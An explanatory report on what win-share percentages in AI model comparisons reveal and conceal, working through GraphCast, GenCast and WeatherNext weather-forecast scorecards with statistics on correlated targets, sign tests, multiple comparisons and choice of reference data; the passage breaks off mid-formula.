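# What a percentage-of-targets-won score shows and hides about an AI model

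## How a percentage-of-targets-won figure is computed

When AI developers announce a new model, they often compare it with a rival on a list of targets, count those on which the new model scored better, and report the result as a percentage or a fraction. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported that Google DeepMind's weather model of the same name significantly outperformed the leading European forecast on 90% of 1,380 targets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) found that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its head-to-head accuracy comparisons with 29 other language models. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reported that specialist physicians rated AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, above primary care doctors on 30 of 32 axes.

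These figures look alike and are easy to quote. How much they tell a prospective user depends on some simple arithmetic.

### Targets, opponents and the win share

A target is one thing on which an evaluator compares two models: temperature at one height three days ahead, one benchmark, or one rating axis. The opponent is the model, system or group of people against which the evaluator counts wins. The margin is how much better or worse the model does on a target, usually as a percentage of the opponent's error. For a model A and an opponent B:

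margin = (error of A − error of B) / error of B

A margin of −10% therefore means that A's error is a tenth smaller than B's. The win share keeps only the sign of the margin. For K targets it is

W = (1/K) × (number of targets on which A's error is below B's)

When a higher score is better, as with accuracy, the comparison is reversed. Two equally good models would each get a share of about 0.5.

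Some evaluators count any difference in A's favour as a win, while others count only statistically significant differences, meaning those that chance would rarely produce if the two sides were equal. Tu and colleagues counted only significant differences. They found none on the two axes missing from AMIE's 30, so neither AMIE nor the doctors won those. Reviewers of medical trials have long experience with counting significant results, and they distrust it. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, a chapter of the standard handbook for such reviews, call vote counting by statistical significance unacceptable. A small trial can miss a real effect, so the tally mixes up how well a treatment works with how many patients each trial had. A benchmark with few questions has the same problem. Counting by direction alone avoids it, and reviewers accept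 that method when they cannot combine the measured effects.

A model can also have more than one opponent. Liang and colleagues average its win share over every other model in their comparison. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) likens this method to a Borda count, the election rule that gives a candidate a point for each rival a voter ranks lower.

### Terms from weather forecasting

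Weather centres routinely score their forecasts on large grids of targets, and much of the best evidence about win counts comes from them. This report uses a few of their terms throughout.

The lead time of a forecast is how far into the future it extends. AI models are usually compared on medium-range forecasts, which have lead times of about one to fourteen days.

A reanalysis is a gridded reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The usual one is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has hourly values back to 1940 on a grid of roughly 30 km. Developers train many AI weather models on ERA5 and then grade them against it. Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues caution in *WeatherBench 2* (2023) that ERA5 is itself a model simulation, closer to the truth for some variables than for others, and that its rainfall values sometimes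 differ widely from rain gauge measurements.

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the usual error measure for a forecast with a single value. The evaluator squares the difference between forecast and outcome at each grid point, which makes large misses count heavily. The evaluator then averages the squares, weighting each by the area its point represents, and takes the square root.

An ensemble is a set of forecasts from one system, typically 10 to 100, that together show how uncertain the outcome is. Forecasters produce it by starting the model from slightly different conditions.

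The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the usual error measure for forecasts given as probability distributions, and lower is better. For each possible value, it compares the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below that value with what happened (1 if it was, 0 if not). It squares these differences and adds them up across all values. For a single-valued forecast, the CRPS equals the absolute error, as *WeatherBench Probability* (2022) notes. The ordinary formula slightly penalises ensembles with few members. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) uses a "fair" version that removes this penalty, which matters when the ensembles being compared differ in size.

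Forecasters lay these scores out on a scorecard. ECMWF's scorecard for testing changes to its own system covers variables, heights, lead times and ten regions. The colour of each cell deepens with the margin, and a frame marks a statistically significant difference. Google Research's *WeatherBench 2* website has similar scorecards for AI models, which compare them with one ECMWF system on RMSE and another on CRPS. The win share is the fraction of cells that have the winning colour, regardless of how deep the colour is.

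### A ten-target example

Suppose an evaluator compares models A and B on ten targets. A's error is 2% smaller than B's on nine of them and 30% larger on the tenth. A's win share is 90%, but its average margin is (9 × −2% + 30%) / 10 = +1.2%, so its error is on average 1.2% larger than B's.

Now the evaluator adds ten targets that nearly duplicate ones A already wins, such as temperature at heights slightly above and below those on the list. A wins all ten, so its share rises to 19 out of 20, or 95%, although the additions reveal nothing new about either model. They also change the sign of the average margin, so averaging doesn't protect against padding. If the evaluator instead splits the tenth target, which A loses, into five near-copies, A's share falls. The share also depends on the opponent. It rises to 100% against a weaker model, C, which matches B on the first nine targets but has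 a 40% larger error on the tenth.

| Comparison | A's win share | A's average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Ten original targets, against B | 90% | 1.2% worse |
| Ten near-copies of A's wins added | 95% | 0.4% better |
| Tenth target split into five near-copies | 64% | 9.4% worse |
| Ten original targets, against C | 100% | 2.5% better |

A's forecasts of the original ten quantities are the same in every row. The score changes only because the targets and opponent change, and the developer usually chooses both.

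The count also ignores how much harm an error on each target causes. If the tenth target matters s times as much as each of the others, and harm grows in proportion to the margin, then A does less harm than B overall whenever 30 × s is less than 18, or s is below 0.6. Many users could happily choose A if the tenth target is wind 20 km up, but they should probably choose B if it is the temperature during a heatwave, even though the win share is 90% in both cases.

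### The sign test and the case for counting wins

None of this makes the average margin the better summary in general. The example suited it, because every margin was a sensible size.

Wins can be counted across targets that are measured in different units. An evaluator cannot add an error in degrees to an error in pascals, or either of them to a rating on a five-point scale, but can always check which side did better on each target. Percentage margins also avoid the problem of units, but they can become very large when the opponent's error is close to zero. Suppose that on the tenth target B errs in one case in a thousand and A in four. The margin is +300%, and this difference of three cases in a thousand makes A's average across the ten targets 28% worse, while its win share stays at 90%. One extreme value cannot dominate a count, which is an advantage when some targets are noisy or some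 errors are tiny.

A count also supports a very simple statistical test. DelSole and Tippett (2016), in *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks*, recommend it for comparing two forecasts. If A and B are equally good, each comparison is like the toss of a fair coin. Let N be the number of comparisons, leaving out ties, and m the smaller of A's wins and A's losses. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is

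p = 2 × [C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,m)] / 2^N

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to pick i comparisons out of N. This is the sign test. By convention the evaluator rejects equal skill when p falls below 5%. For nine wins out of ten, p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 1,024, or about 2.1%, so A passes. With 32 independent comparisons, 23 wins are enough.

The test requires no assumptions about how the errors are distributed, and it works with almost any rule for deciding which forecast of an event was better, including rules based on categories. Standard tests on mean square error are less reliable here because they treat the two models' scores as independent samples, but different forecasts tend to fail on the same events.

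DelSole and Tippett also draw the count as a walk that steps up each time A does better and down each time B does. If the models are equally good, the walk ends within about 2√N steps of its starting level 95% of the time. They tried this on monthly forecasts, made two and a half months ahead, of sea surface temperature in the part of the Pacific that forecasters watch for El Niño. One American model, CFSv2, had a known fault. Its behaviour shifted around 1999, apparently after new satellite data entered the system, so corrections fitted to earlier years no longer worked. When the count started in January 1999, every other model pulled significantly ahead of CFSv2 within a few years, even though the count ignores the size of the errors.

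Each comparison in that study was a month, whereas each comparison in an AI developer's win share is a target. The coin-toss reasoning requires the comparisons to be independent. DelSole and Tippett knew that their months were not independent, because forecast errors persist. They tried several corrections, but none fully removed the problem, so they applied the test unchanged and stated precisely that it rejects the hypothesis that the comparisons are independent tosses of a fair coin. A lopsided count can therefore result from A being better or from the comparisons being linked.

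### The effective number of targets

Linked targets can make the sign test's p-value far too small. With the ten near-copies included, the score is 19 wins out of 20 and p falls from 2.1% to 0.004%, though the evidence has not changed.

Real lists of targets contain many near-copies. Six of the ten regions on ECMWF's scorecard, including Europe, lie inside a seventh, the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. Lam and colleagues left north–south wind out of one of their charts because it is highly correlated with east–west wind, which the chart already included.

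The effective number of targets is the number of independent targets that would carry as much evidence as the correlated ones. Score each target 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses, so that the win share W is the average of K such outcomes. Suppose that every outcome has the same variance v and every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the average is then

Var(W) = (v/K) × (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

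An average of K_eff independent outcomes would have variance v/K_eff. Setting the two equal gives

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0 every target counts in full, and with ρ = 1 the whole list counts as one target. For K = 1,380 and ρ = 0.3, the formula gives 1,380 / 414.7, or about 3.3. Adding more targets barely raises K_eff, because it can never exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective number of targets from 1,380 to about 93.

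The correlation ρ measures how outcomes on different targets vary together from one test period to another. If the comparison were repeated on many different years, and A tended to win on temperature at one height in the same years that it won at the next height up, the two outcomes would be correlated. This correlation can't be estimated from a single scorecard, which has only one win or loss for each target.

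A 90% share is still correct for the year that produced it when K_eff, the effective number of targets, is small, but the share might be very different in another year. If two models are equally good and there are 1,380 independent targets, the standard error of the win share is 1.3 percentage points, and a result of 90% would be essentially impossible. With 3.3 effective targets, the standard error is 27 points, and 90% is only about one and a half standard errors from 50%. A sign test can't reach the 5% significance level with fewer than six independent comparisons, even if one model wins them all. A developer can still have good evidence from elsewhere, for instance by testing each target separately over hundreds of forecasts, as Lam and colleagues did.

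The 0.3 is an illustration, but an ECMWF study suggests that effective numbers this small do occur. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, ran slightly different versions of the centre's model over two and a half years, with 1,885 forecasts from each. When one version did better than another on the pressure pattern in the middle of the lower atmosphere, it also tended to do better at most other heights there, on wind, and at lead times several days either side. Relative humidity was less closely related, with a correlation of around 0.5. Geer set aside the tropics, the stratosphere and the first days of the forecast, ignored correlations below 0.1, and was left with about four independent scores, one for days 3 to 6 and one for days 7 to 10 in each hemisphere.

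One of Geer's pairs of versions differed only in the order in which the computer added up certain numbers, so scientifically they were the same model. Yet over blocks of 230 forecasts, one would sometimes lead the other for three or four forecast days in a row, which looks just like a run of wins on a scorecard. Geer's figure of four does not apply directly to a comparison between an AI model and a physical one, because those differ in larger and more lasting ways than his nearly identical versions did. The grouping of scores that rise and fall together probably applies better, since much of it comes from large weather systems that span many heights and last for days.

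## GraphCast's 90% of 1,380 targets and the problem of correlated targets

Google DeepMind (2023) also cited GraphCast's win share of about 90% in its launch announcement. Newer weather models have since overtaken GraphCast, but its developers documented their win share unusually well. Lam and colleagues published the scorecard, explained most of the choices behind it, and listed p-values for more than a hundred individual targets, so readers can examine how the 90% was calculated.

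GraphCast starts from two snapshots of the world's weather, six hours apart. It predicts the next snapshot, then feeds each prediction back in to get the one after, up to ten days ahead. Its developers trained it on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and tested it on 2018. They compared it with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, which meteorologists generally considered the most accurate forecast that gives a single value for each quantity.

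### How the list reached 1,380 targets

Lam's team scored five quantities at 13 heights: temperature, humidity, east–west wind, north–south wind and geopotential, which describes the pressure pattern. They also scored four quantities near the surface: temperature, the same two wind components and sea-level pressure. They checked each of these 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 lead times, every 12 hours up to ten days, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the smaller RMSE on 90.3% of the targets, and its advantage was statistically significant on 89.9%. The abstract of the journal article, *Learning skillful medium range global weather forecasting*, gives the second figure as 90%.

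In their first preprint, Lam and colleagues had twice as many targets. They checked the same 69 combinations every six hours, which gave 40 lead times and 2,760 targets, and GraphCast won 90.0% of them. They later halved the list to keep GraphCast from starting with later observations than HRES, not to address correlation. ERA5 snapshots include some observations made after their nominal time, up to nine hours after for midnight and noon (UTC) but only three for 6 am and 6 pm. The starting data for HRES always include three hours of later observations, so the team switched to forecasts that start and end at 6 am or 6 pm.

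The win share barely changed when half the targets were dropped, although the starting times changed as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer targets. This result would be expected if a forecast for five and a quarter days ahead adds almost no information to the forecasts for five days and five and a half days. GraphCast builds each step from the one before, so an error at one lead time carries over to the next.

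The wind targets overlap even more. Wind accounts for 28 of the 69 combinations. In the preprint, the errors of its east–west and north–south components had an average correlation of 0.99981, yet the scorecard counts both. Dropping north–south wind would remove 280 targets, about a fifth of the list.

The correlation is probably that high partly because both errors grow with lead time, so it doesn't prove that the same model always wins on both components. The published p-values, which cover 24 pairs of wind targets, are a more direct check. In 23 of those pairs, the result (GraphCast better, HRES better or no significant difference) is the same for both components. The exception is the ten-day forecast of wind in the stratosphere, where HRES was significantly better on east–west wind but not on north–south wind.

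Lam's team also compared GraphCast with Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model, this time leaving out north–south wind at the surface. That left 252 targets (nine quantities at 28 lead times), and GraphCast won 250 of them (99.2%). It lost the other two, the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up at 6 and 12 hours ahead, where its error was 1.7% larger.

### Where GraphCast lost to HRES

Meteorologists usually label heights by air pressure in hectopascals (hPa). Pressure falls from about 1,000 hPa at sea level to 100 hPa at roughly 16 km and 50 hPa at roughly 20 km, the two highest levels on the scorecard. Leaving out the 50 hPa level raises GraphCast's share of significant wins from 89.9% of 1,380 targets to 96.9% of 1,280, and leaving out both levels raises it to 99.7% of 1,180. Google DeepMind also quoted the 99.7% in its launch announcement, as the result for the troposphere, the layer of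 air nearest the ground.

Each level contains 100 targets (five quantities at 20 lead times), so the three percentages are enough to work out where GraphCast fell short. The ranges allow for rounding.

| Part of the scorecard | Targets | GraphCast's significant wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hPa | 100 | 0 or 1 |
| 100 hPa | 100 | 63 or 64 |
| Everything lower down | 1,180 | 1,176 or 1,177 |

GraphCast failed to win 139 or 140 targets significantly, and about 136 of these were in the top two pressure levels. They look like one weakness counted many times in the scorecard. During training, the developers weighted each level in proportion to its air pressure, so all the levels at 50 hPa and above together carried only 0.66% of the total weight. Lam and colleagues think this may partly explain the weakness, but they describe the problem as poorly understood.

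All three percentages are correct, and the headline figure depends on which heights are counted. A different choice could also have lowered that figure. GraphCast forecasts 37 heights, nine of which are at 50 hPa or higher up. The scorecard includes only one of those nine, because the team took its 13 heights from WeatherBench, an existing benchmark. Using all 37 heights would have produced 3,780 targets. If HRES had won every target at the nine highest levels, GraphCast could have won at most 76% of the total, even with exactly the same forecasts nearer the ground.

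Few people need a forecast for 20 km up, so a user who cares about surface weather could reasonably prefer the 99.7%. But one of the three or four exceptions lower down is the 12-hour forecast of temperature 2 metres above the ground, on which HRES was significantly better (p = 0.037). That forecast is probably among the most widely used, but it counts as only one of the 1,380 targets.

The size of the wins was respectable. In the preprint, the median margin across the 69 combinations was −15% at one day ahead, −19% at three days and −17% at five. The mean margins were weaker, at −9%, −13% and −12%. A margin can't go below −100% but has no upper limit, and on some targets GraphCast's error was more than double that of HRES. Those few bad results weaken the mean, as the tenth target did in the earlier ten-target example.

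### Rainfall and blurring

GraphCast also predicts rainfall, but the scorecard leaves it out. In the preprint, Lam and colleagues said this was because ERA5 and HRES calculate rainfall from other variables instead of modelling it explicitly. In the later version, they cited known biases in ERA5's rainfall data. The second reason is a good one, since there is little point in grading a forecast against a faulty record.

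Including rainfall would have hardly changed GraphCast's win share, even if the model were useless at predicting rain. Rainfall at 20 lead times would have added 20 targets, and losing all of them would have lowered the share from 90.3% to 89.0%.

Some of GraphCast's wins could have come from blurring alone. If a forecast puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, RMSE penalises it twice, once where it predicted the storm and once where the storm occurred. A forecast that spreads a weak storm over the whole area gets a better score, although it may be less useful. Training GraphCast to minimise squared error makes its forecasts blurrier at longer lead times. HRES solves physical equations, which does not cause this blurring.

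Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring both systems. They split each forecast into waves of different lengths. For every quantity and lead time, they used data from 2017 to work out how much to damp each wavelength to minimize the RMSE. With both systems blurred this way, GraphCast won 88.0% of the 1,380 targets.

That result supports GraphCast's lead, but it also shows a limit of the count, which ignores margins. The blurring generally narrowed the gap between the systems but rarely changed which one won, so the win share moved by only about two points even though part of GraphCast's margin had come from blurring. The filter was also fairly crude, because it treated every place on the globe alike and so could not keep the sharp detail along coasts and mountains while smoothing the rest. A better filter might have closed more of the gap, particularly for surface temperature.

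### False positives in correlated scores

The scorecard has about 1,240 significant wins. Some results of this kind arise by chance, and Geer showed how easily this happens by comparing two scientifically identical versions of ECMWF's model. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, tiny rounding differences grew until the two versions' forecasts visibly diverged. Neither version was better, so any significant difference between them had to be a false positive.

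Yet with the ordinary significance test, five of his eight blocks of 230 forecasts showed at least one "significant" improvement. Geer found two causes. The first is that successive forecasts tend to have similar scores, so 230 of them carry less information than 230 independent forecasts. For forecasts 12 hours apart, he recommended widening the margin of error by about 22%.

The second cause is the number of tests. If each of N independent tests has a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^N. That chance is 19% for the four independent scores that Geer identified in the troposphere outside the tropics. A researcher who tries three new versions of a model and checks all four scores for each runs 12 tests, and has almost an even chance of at least one false positive.

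The Šidák correction restores the intended risk by making each test stricter. To be 95% confident that there are no false positives among N independent tests, the researcher requires each one to reach a confidence level of

c = 0.95^(1/N)

With N = 12, c is 99.6%, so a difference has to exceed 2.87 standard errors to count as significant, instead of the usual 1.96. N should be the number of independent tests. Using the number of cells on a scorecard would make the correction far too strict, which is one reason Geer needed an estimate of how many of his scores were independent.

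Lam and colleagues used Geer's method to correct for correlation between successive forecasts. This reduced their 730 forecasts (two a day throughout 2018) to an effective sample of between 16 and 501, depending on the target. They then tested every target at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests.

Correcting for multiple comparisons changes few of the results. Even if all 1,380 targets were independent, which is the harshest assumption, the Šidák correction would require a p-value below 0.0037%. The team published p-values for 117 targets, covering three lead times and seven heights. They chose the heights to include every inconclusive result at those lead times, so the sample should not overstate GraphCast's performance. GraphCast won 94 of the 117 significantly, and 90 of those wins meet the stricter threshold. Of the other four, three are at 100 hPa and one is surface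 temperature ten days ahead.

### Field significance

Climate scientists have a similar problem with maps. Suppose a researcher tests whether rainfall is related to the temperature of the Pacific at each of 1,380 points on a map. If there is no relation anywhere, about 69 points (5%) will still pass the test. If the points are independent, a count much above 83 would be surprising. But neighbouring points tend to have similar weather, so whole regions pass or fail together. In the extreme case, the map is just four equal blocks, and all the points in a block pass or fail together. There is then a 19% chance that at least a quarter of the map will look significant even though there is no relation.

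A result has field significance if the number of passes is larger than chance would usually produce, given how the points are correlated. *Field Significance* (DelSole and Tippett, 2022) describes several ways to test for it, beginning with a method that Livezey and Chen proposed in 1983. In that test, the researcher simulates many datasets that contain no real relation but have realistic correlations between neighbouring points, counts the passes in each, and checks whether the real count is higher than 95% of the simulated ones. Another approach is to estimate how many independent points the map is equivalent to. *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field* (1999) lists field significance among the uses of that number.

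An evaluator could adapt the idea to a scorecard by tossing a coin for each week of forecasts to decide whether to swap the two systems' names. Each swap would apply to all 1,380 targets at once, to preserve the correlations between them. Repeating the whole procedure a few thousand times would show how often a 90% share occurs by chance if the two systems are interchangeable.

Field significance applies to the whole map, but researchers usually also want to know which points to believe. In *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, Wilks (2016) complains that the dominant practice is still to report every point that passes its own test. He recommends controlling the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of reported results that are spurious. To do this, the researcher sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at rank i, that is no larger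 than 0.05 × i/N. The points with p-values up to that rank count as significant.

The method that Wilks recommends is strict when only a few points pass and lenient when most do, because false positives are then a small share of the total. Of GraphCast's 117 published p-values, 114 pass the ordinary 5% test, 94 in favour of GraphCast and 20 in favour of HRES. All 114 also pass Wilks's method.

### Strength of evidence and breadth of ability

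Correlation between targets does not make any of GraphCast's wins false. If the model really is better on temperature 1.5 km up, also being better on temperature 800 metres up does not weaken that result. The overall result does not depend on having many independent targets either. If the whole scorecard amounted to just four independent tests and the two systems were equally good, the chance of all four coming out significantly in GraphCast's favour would be 0.025^4, or about one in 2.6 million.

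The margins also support this conclusion. GraphCast's error on the pressure pattern in the middle of the troposphere was 7% to 14% smaller than that of HRES. By comparison, when Geer removed one of seven similar satellite instruments from ECMWF's system, forecast errors grew by about 0.5%, and he calculated that detecting a change of that size takes more than 400 forecasts. By the measure that Lam's team used, GraphCast was clearly the better system across most of the atmosphere in 2018.

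GraphCast's 1,380 targets all come from the same 365 days of weather, so they are not 1,380 independent pieces of evidence. A second test year would have added more evidence than any number of extra heights or lead times.

The number is no better as a measure of how many different things GraphCast does well. Geer's estimate of four can't simply replace it, because it came from nearly identical models. He also set aside the tropics, the stratosphere and the first days of the forecast. These are all on GraphCast's scorecard and would raise the estimate, as would humidity and surface temperature. But two of his four scores differ from the other two only in the hemisphere they cover, and GraphCast's targets are global averages, which would lower it. Anything from about five to a few dozen different things seems plausible.

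Some of the best evidence of GraphCast's range comes from two tests outside the 90% figure, which are more useful to a prospective user than another hundred cells on the scorecard would be. Lam and colleagues tested its predictions of tropical cyclone tracks, using four years of data because cyclones are rare. GraphCast was significantly more accurate than HRES at lead times from 18 hours to almost five days. It also predicted atmospheric rivers, the narrow bands of moist air that bring much of the US West Coast's rain, with errors 10% to 25% smaller than those of HRES. The developers had not trained it specifically for either task.

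## GenCast and WeatherNext: how the opponent, score and reference data change the percentage

GraphCast makes a single forecast. Google DeepMind's next weather model, GenCast, makes an ensemble, so its developers needed a different opponent and score. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) compares GenCast with ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets in 2019.

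GenCast's percentage isn't directly comparable with GraphCast's 90%, because the two lists of targets differ. The public archive of ENS forecasts has all 50 ensemble members at only eight atmospheric levels, all in the troposphere. GenCast's list therefore leaves out the two highest levels on GraphCast's scorecard, where GraphCast had nearly all its failures. Without those levels, GraphCast won 99.7% of its targets.

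### One set of forecasts, several win shares

Price and colleagues report several other shares for the same GenCast forecasts.

| Score | Rule for a win | Targets | GenCast's share against ENS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS | Significantly better | 1,320 | 97.2% |
| CRPS, beyond 36 hours | Significantly better | 1,188 | 99.6% |
| RMSE of the ensemble's average | As good or better | 1,320 | 96% |
| RMSE of the ensemble's average | Significantly better | 1,320 | 78% |
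| CRPS of regional averages | Better | 5,400 | 98.1% |
| CRPS of regional maximums | Better | 5,400 | 97.6% |

The preprint of *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) gave slightly different numbers: 97.4% for the headline share, 99.8% beyond 36 hours, and 82% for significant wins on RMSE. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *GenCast predicts weather and the risks of extreme conditions* (Price and Willson, 2024), combines the final paper's 97.2% with the preprint's 99.8%. The two headline shares differ by about three targets.

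The percentage falls from 96% to 78% when a win requires a significant lead, because on about 18% of targets GenCast's average forecast was at least as accurate as that of ENS but not significantly more accurate. Scoring by CRPS instead of RMSE raises the 78% to 97.2%. RMSE measures only the error of the 50 members' average, while CRPS also measures how well the members express uncertainty.

The choice of score can matter much more for a weaker model. GenCast's developers also built a simpler model that makes one rather blurry forecast, and turned it into an ensemble by adding noise to its starting conditions. It matched or beat ENS on 86% of targets when they scored regional averages, but on only 50% when they scored regional maximums, because blurring flattens peaks but has little effect on averages.

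The cut at 36 hours also hides GenCast's lower share of wins before that point. The percentages imply that GenCast failed to win 37 targets, 32 of them among the 132 targets in the first 36 hours. Its share in that period was therefore about 76%, which neither the paper nor the announcement mentions.

### WeatherNext 2 and the ceiling at 100%

Google now runs a version of GenCast as part of its WeatherNext family of forecasting models. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) compared that version with its successor, WeatherNext 2, on data from 2023. WeatherNext 2 had a significantly better CRPS on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average and by up to 18%. Its ensemble mean had a lower RMSE on 100% of targets, by 5.8% on average.

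A share this high gives little information about the size of the improvement. Suppose that a model's margins follow a bell curve across targets, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the average margin is 2%, the model wins 84% of targets. At 4% it wins 97.7%, and at 6% it wins 99.9%. Doubling the margin to 12% can add only a tenth of a point. The share depends on the ratio of the average margin to its standard deviation across targets, and once that ratio passes about three, the share can barely rise.

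Alet and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They tested two smaller versions of WeatherNext 2, about the size of GenCast, and compared both full models with ENS.

| Comparison | Win share | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Small WeatherNext 2, trained one step ahead, against GenCast | 91% | 2.7% better |
| Small WeatherNext 2, trained up to eight steps ahead, against GenCast | 99.8% | 4.0% better |
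| Full WeatherNext 2 against GenCast | 99.9% | 6.5% better |
| GenCast against ENS | 96.5% | 4.7% better |
| Full WeatherNext 2 against ENS | 99.3% | 10.8% better |

The margin in the third row is over 50% larger than in the second, but the share is only 0.1 points higher. The share can also rank comparisons in the wrong order. The second row has a higher share than the fourth but a smaller margin, probably because WeatherNext 2 and GenCast are similar models, so the margin between them varies less from target to target.

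Quoting a margin helps only if it is typical. Google's *WeatherNext evaluations*, a web page for developers, gives WeatherNext 2's improvement over GenCast as "around 10-20%". That range describes its best targets, since the average improvement in the paper is 6.5%.

Another reason for caution is that WeatherNext 2's developers trained it to minimise CRPS, the score they then used for the comparison. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) points out that training on the evaluation score gives AI models an unfair advantage over physics-based ones, which do not optimise any particular score. This advantage probably explains only part of WeatherNext 2's lead, because the model also did better on tropical cyclone tracks, which its developers had not trained this version to predict directly.

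### Stronger versions of the same opponent

ECMWF doubled the resolution of ENS on 27 June 2023, partway through Alet and colleagues' test year. GenCast's average margin over ENS fell by about a third, from 5.6% before the upgrade to 3.7% afterwards, but the share of targets it won fell only from 97.0% to 95.0%. Some of the change may be seasonal, since the two periods cover different halves of the year.

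A second way to strengthen ENS is to correct its output. Raw forecasts have consistent errors, such as being too cold in a particular valley, and weather services routinely use statistics to remove these before publishing them. Price and colleagues followed standard practice by comparing raw GenCast with raw ENS, but many users see only corrected versions of ENS forecasts.

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast and WeatherNext 2 with both raw and statistically corrected ENS forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% better than that of raw ENS, and WeatherNext 2's was 25% better. A simple statistical correction improved ENS's CRPS by 14%. Against corrected ENS, GenCast's margin therefore shrinks to less than 4% and WeatherNext 2's to about 13%. Both models still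 win, so a count of wins would be the same against either version of ENS.

### Scoring each system against its own analysis

An analysis is a weather centre's best estimate of the atmosphere at one moment, made by combining recent observations with a short forecast. Forecasts start from an analysis, and evaluators usually grade them against later ones. In the 2019 test, Price and colleagues graded GenCast against ERA5 and ENS against ECMWF's operational analysis, because each had started from that kind of data. Two analyses of the same moment differ systematically in places, especially over mountains, so a forecast graded against the other system's analysis would already have an error at hour zero.

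The drawback is that the two systems are then graded against different reference datasets, one of which may be easier to match. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can matter. Its AI system produces an analysis directly from observations, with smoother humidity fields than ERA5's. When forecasts of humidity about 3 km up were graded against this analysis instead of ERA5, every system tested, including ENS, appeared to gain 12 to 24 hours of lead time, although the forecasts were the same.

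A smooth analysis contains less fine detail for a forecast to miss. If an analysis always showed the long-term average, a forecast that always predicted that average would get a perfect CRPS of zero. The effect varies by quantity and nearly vanished for the pressure pattern in the middle of the troposphere, which has little fine detail. Gupta and colleagues recommend grading every system in headline comparisons against one fixed reference that no AI model produced.

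ERA5 is coarser than the operational analysis, so GenCast may have had the easier target in 2019. When Alet and colleagues graded both systems against the operational analysis, GenCast's share fell only slightly, to 96.5% (see the table above). But Google had by then fine-tuned GenCast on that analysis, so the result does not show how the original model would have done.

When Wessel and colleagues tested the original model on temperatures in 2020, it clearly beat ENS with ERA5 as the reference for both, but came last of all the models with the operational analysis as the reference. The fine-tuned models clearly beat ENS at forecasting extreme heat when graded against the operational analysis, but their results were mixed against ERA5, and they lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas. A model learns the biases in its training data, and reproducing them improves its score when the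 evaluator uses the same data as the reference.

### Weather stations, radar and rain gauges

Station observations can help settle such disagreements. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against data from 5,778 weather stations, the fine-tuned models beat ENS again, but WeatherNext 2's advantage in predicting record heat three days ahead was 10%, compared with 24% when the reference was the operational analysis. Other AI models have done worse, and the 2026 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* warns that AI models may have no advantage over physics-based ones against station data, even if they do well against ERA5.

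Station observations are closer to what users experience, but *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) lists imperfect measurements, uneven coverage and breaks in individual stations' records as problems. Weather centres also use station reports to make the analyses, so the two are not fully independent. *Verification against in-situ observations for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (2023) notes that ECMWF's scorecards include results against both analyses and observations, which seems sensible.

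Google's latest model, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), relies much more on observations. It takes in satellite images as well as analyses, and part of it learns to predict station readings directly. The developers kept 5% of the land stations out of training and tested the model on airport stations from this group. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature at these stations was up to 30% better than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40% better than ENS's. Neither opponent had any correction fitted to station readings beyond a simple adjustment for altitude, so a weather service would already get some of this gain by correcting its forecasts.

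The GenCast and WeatherNext 2 scorecards, like GraphCast's, leave out rainfall because the developers did not trust the reference data. Rasp and colleagues instead scored WeatherNext 3's rainfall forecasts against three references. At early lead times, the model improved the CRPS by up to 60% when scored against the global satellite product IMERG, up to 30% against US radar, and up to 10% against rain gauges. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the gauge test used daily totals and the other two used six-hour totals. But the largest gain is against IMERG, one of the datasets WeatherNext 3 learned to predict.

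The model makes two rainfall forecasts, one trained on IMERG and one on Google's own rainfall estimates. The IMERG-trained forecast scores better when IMERG is the reference, and the other scores better against radar and daily gauge totals. An evaluator with only one of these references could pick the wrong forecast.

### Margins expressed as lead time

Rasp and colleagues don't give the percentage of targets won in their text. They write that WeatherNext 3 beats WeatherNext 2 on "a majority" of targets above the surface, and emphasise the margin, roughly 5% at medium range. They translate this into about six extra hours of lead time at the same skill.

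The translation works as follows. If A is the better model, its gain g at lead time t is the number of hours for which

error of A at (t + g) = error of B at t

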